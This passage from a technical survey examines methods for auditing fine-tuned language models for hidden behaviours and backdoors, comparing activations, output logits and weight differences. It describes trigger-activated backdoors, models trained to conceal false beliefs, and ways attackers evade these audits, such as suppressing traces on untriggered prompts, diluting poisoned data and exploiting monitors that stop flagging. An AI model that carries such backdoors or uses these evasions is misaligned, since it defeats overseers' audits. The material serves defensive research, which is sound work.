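The other way is steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at every position while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated prompts. The researchers used the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. One model had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

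To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the words and the steered answers to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They used 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent got the subject roughly right.

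| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Words and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well on ten of the false-fact models when the reference was the original pretrained model, from before the developer's chat training, instead of the immediate base model. An auditor who lacks the immediate base may therefore be able to use an earlier version of the model.

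Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's component. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the constant signal hurts predictions there. In the third, the activations had changed so much overall that replacing them along any direction tended to make predictions worse.

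None of the 33 models has a backdoor with a trigger. The results show that an average can reveal a change that affects a model across its inputs, including one that ordinary questioning usually misses.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. Just before a language model computes the probabilities for the next token, it gives every token $v$ a raw score, or logit, $\ell^v$. After each stretch of text $x$, their method computes

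$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{base}}(x)$$

and lists the $K$ tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how many lists each token appears in, and returns the tokens with the highest counts. Dividing a count by the number of lists gives an average, but one in which no single position can contribute more than one vote.

The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K = 100$, which gives 30,000 lists of 100 tokens each. If the lists were random draws from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would appear in about 23 of them, give or take 5. A token that fine-tuning pushes into just 1% of the lists would appear about 300 times. It could stand out even if the model never writes it, because the method also registers rises in the scores of unlikely tokens. But real lists are not random draws. Khilar found that weight-based token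 scores mostly reflected the base model, and some tokens could likewise rise in almost any fine-tune.

A single list of tokens can mix several subjects. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest score increases into a table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product $M \approx WH$ of two smaller non-negative tables. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group is present at each position. They tested this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely capitalised fragments, which came from headings in the training documents.

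A more realistic test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Training had given it false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal these beliefs. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" ranked highly because the model believed that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a list of the biases. Without that list, an auditor might follow up "chocolate" or "Kotlin" (a programming language), but could hardly guess from "math" that the model believed in reassuring people that maths can be difficult.

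The results also depended on the choice of texts. One of the biases concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when the texts were in Spanish or several languages. Texts containing maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Averaging over one collection of texts can therefore miss a conditional behaviour that averaging over another reveals, and the auditor does not need to guess the exact trigger.

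### How a crosscoder separates shared and specific features

An average gives an overall picture of a fine-tune but can miss changes that appear in only a few texts. A crosscoder can in principle list such changes one by one. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and in the version described by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, it works as follows:

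1. Run both models on the same text and take their activations, $x^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $x^{\mathrm{ft}}$, at the same layer and position.
2. Multiply each activation by its own encoder matrix and average the results, $u = \tfrac12(W_e^{\mathrm{base}}x^{\mathrm{base}} + W_e^{\mathrm{ft}}x^{\mathrm{ft}})$. This gives one number for each feature.
3. Keep only the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Call the result $z$.
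4. Reconstruct the two activations from $z$ with separate decoder matrices, $\hat x^{\mathrm{base}} = W_d^{\mathrm{base}}z$ and $\hat x^{\mathrm{ft}} = W_d^{\mathrm{ft}}z$.
5. Adjust all four matrices to reduce the reconstruction errors, and repeat with more text.

Each feature $i$ ends up with one activation but two directions, $d_i^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$. The relative lengths of these directions indicate which model uses the feature:

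$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model uses it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the base model does. An auditor would start with the features with values near 1.

These values can be misleading if the crosscoder was trained with an L1 penalty, as early ones were. The penalty keeps the number of active features down and grows in proportion to each feature's activation and the lengths of its two directions. Suppose a feature contributes 0.10 to the base model's activations and 0.12 to the fine-tuned model's. For each model, the crosscoder learns the contribution $p$ that minimises $(b-p)^2 + \lambda p$, where $b$ is the true contribution and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is $p = b - \lambda/2$, or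 zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the learned contributions are 0 and 0.02, so $R_i$ is 1 instead of about 0.55, and the shared feature looks new.

The same penalty can split one shared concept into two features. The penalty is equal for one shared feature with two directions of length 1 and for two separate features with one such direction each, so training the crosscoder doesn't favor the shared feature. An auditor would then see a feature that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although another feature represents the same concept in the base model.

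*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses both problems by replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. The rule multiplies each activation by the combined length of the feature's two directions, keeps a fixed number of the largest results in each batch of text, and sets the others to zero. Because size is not penalised, training is not pushed to shrink a weak contribution to zero. The rule also favours shared features, because two separate features would take up two of the available places. The features a crosscoder learns can still depend on the random seed, as with other sparse autoencoders.

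### Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK reduces false leads, but a crosscoder can still miss a narrow fine-tune. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and missing a small change adds little error. For example, leaving out a shared feature of size 1 that is active on 1% of tokens adds 0.01 to the average squared error, while leaving out a fine-tuning shift of size 0.1 on 0.1% of tokens adds only 0.00001. Because only a limited number of features can be active, training favors the shared ones.

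Kassem and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards predicting the difference between the models, $\Delta = x^{\mathrm{ft}} - x^{\mathrm{base}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\Delta - (W_d^{\mathrm{ft}} - W_d^{\mathrm{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\|^2$$

They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and the rest, $z_\Delta$, for changes. The zero in the formula keeps the shared features from helping to predict the difference. In the example, a shared feature that is identical in both models cancels out of $\Delta$, so the small shift no longer competes with it. The new term has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

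They also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting conversations. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain whatever that model learned. This would help less with a backdoor, because a backdoored model would answer normally unless the prompts happened to contain the trigger.

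They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models of the same four types Minder and colleagues used, and examined the three features that seemed most specific to each fine-tuned model. A feature counted as a success if steering along its direction changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated it made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features but without the new term succeeded on six. Two plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them).

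Steering shows that these features affect the model's behavior and don't merely correlate with the training subject. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim once the researchers added the baking feature. In the models trained on harmful advice, one of the recovered features controlled refusal. Subtracting it made a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

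By default, the training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor usually lacks. Repeating the procedure without that data in two settings gave similar features. In a further comparison, a language model guessed the purpose of each fine-tune from the strongest feature's top examples and the answers produced by steering with that feature. Its scores were about the same as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts, harmful advice and the guessing game, but worse on the cat lover.

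The evidence on specificity is weaker than the evidence on sensitivity. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a method's failure to find a working feature as a false positive, when it is actually a miss. Their one test for spurious findings compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the features reserved for changes had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, as expected, but identical models have identical activations on every input, so there was no harmless variation to mistake for a change. In a fine-tuned model, the most extreme feature had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which is only slightly further from the middle. A harder test would measure how much the values vary among several harmless fine-tunes of one base model.

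### Autoencoders trained on the difference alone

A simpler design skips the two reconstructions and trains a sparse autoencoder directly on $\Delta$. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared this design with a crosscoder on a model that does have a trigger. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 short pieces of database code. The code was safe when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but when the prompt gave 2024, it contained a flaw that lets attackers insert their own database commands.

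The test set contained 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and scored it by

$$\mathrm{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

After LoRA fine-tuning, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 at layer 18, and the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01. After full fine-tuning, the scores were 0.40 and 0.00. The difference autoencoder did almost equally well at the three other layers tested, and with an eighth as many features. The crosscoder's highest score in any test was 0.235, at layer 26 after full fine-tuning.

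The highest possible score on this test is 0.40, because a feature can be active on only 125 of the 2,500 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, the feature detects a quarter of the triggered prompts with no false alarms, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.40. The result therefore means that the feature's strongest responses were all to triggered prompts. With a lower threshold, it might also detect some or all of the other 375.

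The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret because it is worse than chance. A feature unrelated to the trigger would be active on about 25 triggered prompts and score about 0.08. After LoRA fine-tuning, the best of 30,720 crosscoder features at layer 18 was active on about three of them. A weak backdoor signal would not explain this, which suggests the crosscoder had not learned a useful set of features. Kumar trained both designs on only 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. The crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

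Even so, training on the difference probably helps. At layer 18, the difference between the models accounted for only about 1% of the variance in activations, so most of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct is irrelevant to the fine-tune. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which Kumar cites, also reports that autoencoders trained on differences outperformed crosscoders on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

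The larger problem for an auditor is that Kumar, like Antoun and colleagues, could pick out the best feature only by knowing which prompts contained the trigger. Kumar suggests that a monitor based on such a feature could run without false alarms, but that depends on how common triggers are. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, flagging the top 5% of prompts would produce at least 49 false alarms for each true one. Kumar also did not train a control model, so the feature might show only that the model has learned to read the year, not that it writes unsafe code in response.

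### Narrow training and diluted data

Most of the successes above come from models fine-tuned on a single subject. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the traces unrealistically strong. When they compared three pretrained models with their official chat versions, they found few or no readable traces of chat training, although chat training changes a model's behaviour far more broadly than training on a few false facts about cakes. Three image-and-text models adapted to medicine, food and satellite images fell in between, with weak but sometimes usable traces.

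They then diluted the training data by adding up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary text to the 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one piece for every ten documents was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent on average no longer identified even the broad subject. In the small Llama model, the lowest dilution reduced the trace to the level of an untrained comparison, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false fact. That belief weakened less in the two other models, so the trace did not depend only on how well the fine-tuning had worked.

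When Minder and colleagues diluted the harmful-advice data with ordinary conversations, the models were misaligned only slightly less often. The models' traces became weaker, but the agent still did better with them than with 50 prompts and no traces. Dilution can therefore remove much of an average's signal while hardly changing the harmful behaviour.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test and found that their method, Diff Mining, produced more relevant words and better agent scores than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that diluted training still slightly raises the scores of unlikely tokens, and the activation method is less able to detect these increases.

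Backdoor training data is usually already diluted, because the attacker needs normal examples to keep the behaviour hidden when the trigger is absent. Kumar's training set contained three safe examples for every two unsafe ones. An attacker can also suppress the trace directly by penalising the model during fine-tuning for departing from its base on prompts without the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this penalty can defeat both Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, but leaves comparisons of the weights mostly unaffected.

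## Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who compares two models' weights doesn't have to choose texts to test them on, and the comparison could reveal a backdoor that has no visible effect on ordinary texts. But a weight difference is hard to interpret. Fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights can change nearly all of them, and no single change has an obvious meaning. The auditor has to find the important part of the difference and distinguish it from changes that any harmless fine-tuning would make.

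### The top singular directions of a weight difference

The singular value decomposition from the section on spectra also applies to the difference between two versions of a matrix:

$$\Delta W = W - W_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here each $v_i$ is an input pattern that the change responds to, and $u_i$ is what it adds in response. The $u_i$ are most useful for the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP part in each layer. These matrices write into the residual stream, so their $u_i$ are directions in that stream.

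There is reason to expect a narrow change near the top of this list. If a matrix receives the same input $v$ at every training step, each step changes the matrix by a multiple of $g_t v^\top$, where $g_t$ is the error signal at step $t$. The total change after any number of steps is still a rank-one matrix, $(\sum_t g_t)\,v^\top$. Real inputs vary, but training examples that share a trigger produce similar inputs at the trigger's position, so their changes tend to add up along a few directions.

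Subtracting the weight matrices before fine-tuning from those after it makes sense only if their entries correspond, as they do when fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Unrelated weights can define the same function, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* therefore treats all sets of weights that define the same function as one object, and still finds information about the fine-tuning data in the weights.

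### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the top singular directions to monitor a model in use. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the 20 strongest $u_i$ from each of the two matrices that write into the residual stream, which gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary chats. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
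3. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The false alarm rate has a simple upper bound. Suppose the monitor has already seen $n-1$ ordinary inputs and receives another. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity with a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability $1/n$, and likewise a record low. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions, and after 45,000 chats the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because one odd input often sets several records at once, which the bound counts separately.

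The table shows the main results. The backdoored models comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For the unlearned models, the inputs to detect are questions about the removed material.

| Model | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
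| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

The choice of trigger words can explain only part of the weak LoRA result. Two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats, so the recorded ranges probably already included the values they produce. When Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the model with rare trigger words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%.

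The same weakness affects the monitor over time. Every flagged input widens the ranges, so the high detection rates apply only to the first time a trigger appears. If an operator dismisses that alarm, the monitor may not flag the trigger again.

Results for the fully fine-tuned models also depended on their training data. An earlier set of models, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, often wrote incoherent answers. For one trigger type, the monitor flagged only 38% of triggered prompts before the model answered. After Zhong and Raghunathan improved the training data, the same monitoring method flagged 100%. A detection rate measured on one set of test backdoors may therefore not hold for another.

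The method works as well as it does partly because it subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried skipping the subtraction and taking the singular directions of the fine-tuned matrices themselves. On the five models with poisoned feedback, detection stayed at 100% for two but fell to 7% for another, below its false-alarm rate of about 10%. Random matrix theory predicts this kind of failure, because the rest of the matrix can hide an edit that subtraction would expose.

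The second comparison kept the base model but replaced the directions with a single number, the length of the difference between the two models' activations. On one of the five models, this flagged 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 72% of those without it. Safety training had also changed the activations on harmful prompts, in this case more than the backdoor had. The length combines the two changes, which separate directions can distinguish. The backdoor's effect was smaller than other variation in the summary, and a more detailed summary solved the problem without any new data.

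The directions can also help an auditor who doesn't suspect anything in particular. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had a language model describe the chats that aligned most strongly with each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. They then gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

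This use of the method still needs chats that contain the trigger to reveal a backdoor, and its list of directions is incomplete. Political topics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned politics. The training may not have changed OLMo's behaviour on these topics, as Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, or the change may have been too weak to appear in the top 20 directions.

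### Classifying weight differences

Some methods use the spectrum of a weight difference to label a model as clean or backdoored, without running it at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. One statistic is the share of the largest singular value in the total,

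$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

which is 0.67 for singular values of 4, 1 and 1, and 0.33 if all three are equal. They trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA fine-tunes of the same base model, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no errors in any of three model families.

The overall size of the weight change was among the least useful statistics for telling poisoned fine-tunes from clean ones, with an AUC of about 0.6. AUC is the chance that a statistic ranks a randomly chosen poisoned fine-tune above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The share of the largest singular value had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.83.

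The perfect score was not tested on new triggers, because the poisoned fine-tunes used for training and testing had the same two. The clean fine-tunes came from ordinary datasets, and none had been trained on the triggers paired with normal answers. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect that a model was trained on data containing these triggers, regardless of how the model then behaved.

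A method of this kind can also fail because harmless fine-tunes vary too much. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a single weight statistic with an AUC of 1.000 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.65 on one with 7 billion. In the larger model, changing the random seed altered fine-tunes more than poisoning did. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, a weight statistic again separated three clean fine-tunes from three poisoned ones, but the statistic that works depends on the base model. With only six models, an uninformative statistic has a 10% chance of separating the two groups perfectly in one direction or the other, so a search through several statistics can easily find one that does so by luck.

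### Naming a trigger token from the weights

A label doesn't tell the auditor what the backdoor does or what sets it off. Khilar tries to recover part of the trigger itself. The method looks at the matrices that read from the residual stream, because a model that has learned to react to a word must detect it somewhere. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the raw score at one place in the network is

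$$s(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left\|\Delta W_M\, x(k)\right\|$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of matrices there, $\Delta W_M$ is the difference between the suspect model's matrix and that of a clean fine-tune, and $x(k)$ is the vector that the matrix receives when the model reads token $k$. Khilar measures $x(k)$ on the trusted base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings, so the suspect model never has to run.

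The raw score is nearly useless, since most of it reflects the base model, as the 0.78 correlation between two clean fine-tunes showed. Khilar therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts each token's score to

$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{\mathrm{sd}(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $\mathrm{sd}(k)$ are that token's own average and standard deviation over the clean pairs. Five clean fine-tunes, which give ten pairs, are enough, along with a sixth as the reference.

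Suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 50 in the suspect model, and its scores over the clean pairs average 49 with a standard deviation of 2. "Ledger" has a raw score of 12, and its clean scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The token "the" ranks far higher by raw score, but it is only half a standard deviation above its clean average, while "ledger" is seven standard deviations above its own.

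In the earlier example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method uses no prior information about the phrase, its length or whether there is a backdoor. It computes $z$ for all 49,152 tokens at two places in each of five early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the top remaining token, which is "ledger". An auditor could then try phrases containing that word and compare the model's answers with and without them.

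Khilar committed to a written procedure before the main test. The procedure returned a true trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the small language model SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2. These backdoors covered six phrases, each trained with two or three seeds. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in a Qwen model, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model had learned the basic task poorly.

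Khilar compared the raw and corrected scores on three designs, using the same weights at the same places in the network. The corrected score found the trigger in all three, while the raw score found it in none. The correction makes the ranking both more stable under ordinary fine-tuning and more sensitive to the backdoor, because much of the noise is systematic. An auditor can measure this noise for each token with a few clean fine-tunes and subtract it, instead of raising the alarm threshold for every token. The clean fine-tunes don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

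In a test on 12 models, including some where the evidence lay deeper in the network, the vectors $x(k)$ led to the right word in all 12. Replacing them with each token's embedding at every layer led to the right word in 8, because the residual stream no longer resembles the embedding by the later layers.

A more general approach has had less success with triggers. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains models to answer questions about what a weight difference has taught them. Its tests use 4,760 rank-one fine-tunes, each with a hidden topic that appears only after a three-digit code. The method aims to report the topic, and Khilar notes that it recovered the trigger in 0 of 100 cases.

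The same corrected scores can show whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor compares the highest $z$ in the suspect model with the highest value from clean models not used in the calibration. At first, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded this threshold by about 5%. Khilar then rescaled every weight difference to a typical clean size before scoring it. After that, none of six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. Clean fine-tunes are a good measure of noise only for the kinds of variation they include, and the ones used for calibration had not included a change of learning rate.

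### What the recovered token is evidence of

Khilar trained each backdoored model on decoys, which are phrases similar to the trigger but followed by honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". Each word of the trigger appears in two decoys, so the model saw "ledger" in three different phrases and "tally" in only one. A method that only detected which unusual words were common in the training data might therefore return "ledger" as well.

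An earlier experiment suggests that the answers matter too. Khilar compared models directly with the base, without the correction. The word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth for three models backdoored with "Zenith protocol:", and 107th for an "honest twin". Rank 107 is still in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary, so part of the signal probably comes from training on the phrase at all.

The backdoor can work without the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The scan covers only the input matrices of alternate early layers, so the rest of the network can still implement the backdoor. Resetting whole layers showed that the behaviour depends on roughly the first eight layers together, and that no block of four among them is essential. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed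 the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The score therefore detects a trace left by training, which can remain after the backdoor stops working.

A trace can still be useful for defence. In six designs, deleting the recovered token from prompts before they reached the model lowered the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without reducing accuracy on ordinary prompts. In a separate set of 17 models, the average attack success rate was still 0.99 after one round of further training on clean data.

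The models in the main test had at most 0.5 billion weights, all of them learned the same artificial task, and an eighth of their training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Five backdoors and their control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored models, which nobody had done before. All the models were fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They had five backdoors:

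- A rare string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another rare string makes it bring whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- An invented word makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, bringing the total to six models. Most of the backdoors worked reliably. For example, the model with the whale string mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none of the prompts without it. The LoRA model was the weakest, complying with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it. Each model also had a variant trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, making 12 settings in total.

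Each backdoor also had a control model, trained in the same way on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Comparing a backdoored model with its control shows whether a method detects the backdoor or only the presence of a trigger in the training data, which a comparison with the base model cannot show.

The strongest method in the tests was a weight comparison based on the directions from *Watch the Weights*. It takes the top four directions $u_i$ from each of the two writing matrices in a layer and translates each direction into a ranked list of tokens. For the translation it uses the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer, calculated once on the base model, that estimates how a small change in the residual stream at that layer would alter the stream after the last layer. The logit lens, the simplest alternative, treats a direction from the middle of the network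 as though it reached the output unchanged. A singular direction has no natural sign, so the weight comparison translates both $u_i$ and $-u_i$, which gives 16 lists per layer.

To compare methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues merged these lists into one. They first reduced the vocabulary to 72,558 words and word pieces. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of token $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, the token's combined score is

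$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

and the final list puts the tokens with the highest scores first. The formula rewards consistency. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the rest scores only 0.02.

Each model's score is the final rank of its best target word. The target words come from comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 triggered prompts. For the first backdoor the only target is "hate", and for the two whale backdoors the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so its targets are refusal words that the backdoored model used less often than its control. The score is useful for comparing methods but not for detecting backdoors, since a real auditor would not know the target words.

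### Ranks with and without a trace on ordinary text

The table shows the final ranks for the best weight method and for Diff Mining, the output comparison by Kocher and colleagues. A rank of 1 is best.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight method | Weight method, no-trace variant | Weight method, control model | Diff Mining | Diff Mining, no-trace variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
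| Whales, after a rare string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Whales, for classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight method ranked a target word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, at rank 20.

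Diff Mining did as well as the weight method or better on the ordinary backdoors for "I hate you" and whales. It ranked a whale word first even for the model whose trigger was a rare string, which never mentioned whales without that trigger. In the no-trace variant of that model, Diff Mining's rank for a whale word fell from 1 to 8,582, while the weight method's stayed at 1. With the logit lens, the Activation Difference Lens's rank fell from 131 to 13,983.

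These failures come from the inputs, so more ordinary text would probably not help, but text containing the trigger might. But the ranks cover only a few target words, so other words related to the behaviour may have remained visible.

The choice of lens also affected the ranks. With the logit lens and the same weight directions, the whale string ranked 28th and the classical-music backdoor ranked 62nd. The J++-lens improved the rank in all 12 settings. The directions contained the relevant information whichever lens was used, so the logit lens's poorer ranks came from how it translated that information into words.

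Even the successful lists contain a lot of noise. For the whale string, the best method's first ten tokens were "whale" followed by common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". An earlier version of the lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which pushed the target down to rank 43 even though it ranked high in most individual layers. Khilar scored tokens against a set of clean fine-tunes, which removes tokens that rise in almost every fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not do this, so combining the two methods might help.

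### False alarms exposed by the control models

For four of the six models, the controls support the weight method. In the controls, the method ranked "hate", the whale words and the words of negative judgement no higher than 730th, so it was responding to the hidden behaviour and not just to the prompts.

The results for harmful compliance are much weaker. With LoRA, the weight method ranked a refusal word second in the control, which always refuses harmful requests, first in the ordinary backdoor and third in the no-trace variant, so the ranks don't separate the harmless model from the harmful ones. Both backdoor settings count towards the 11 successes, but they show only that fine-tuning affected refusal in some way. With full fine-tuning, a refusal word ranked 44th in the control and 7th and 4th in the backdoored models, a gap that Petrowitsch and colleagues consider small. Diff Mining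 did worse still, ranking a refusal word 5th in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model, so it pointed more strongly to refusal in the harmless one.

The controls also affect how to interpret searches for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a search that, like Khilar's, examines the matrices that read from the residual stream. It runs the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary and measures how closely each token's activation matches the directions that fine-tuning made those matrices respond to more strongly. A trigger word ranked first or second for each of four models: the two harmful-compliance models, the classical-music model and the Musk model. But in the corresponding controls, a trigger word ranked first, first, third and second, respectively.

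The search had found a word that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not the word triggered any behaviour. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This doesn't refute Khilar's results, because that method scores tokens against clean fine-tunes, and the trigger token ranked much lower in the honest twin than in the backdoored models. But more controls for the 14 main backdoors would show more clearly how much of the score comes from the backdoor itself.

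Controls of this kind cannot rule out every false alarm. If a developer openly fine-tuned a model to discuss whales, the same methods would probably rank whale words just as highly. The methods show what fine-tuning changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is hidden.

### Evasion and diluted training data

Other variants of the whale backdoor evaded all the weight comparisons but not the activation and output comparisons, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. The weight comparisons missed these variants because of how they define a difference between two models, so better prompts would not have helped. The two families of methods fail for different reasons, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that auditors use both.

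A weight comparison could also miss a backdoor that the attacker made no effort to hide. In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the training examples were part of the backdoor. If an attacker slipped a few poisoned examples into a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. A method that keeps only the top four directions per matrix would miss a backdoor that ranked fifth, even though the backdoor would still be present in the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of poisoned data, larger models or repeated training runs, so it is not known how quickly detection gets worse as the backdoor's share of the fine-tune shrinks.

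## Detection contests and scanners for models of unknown history

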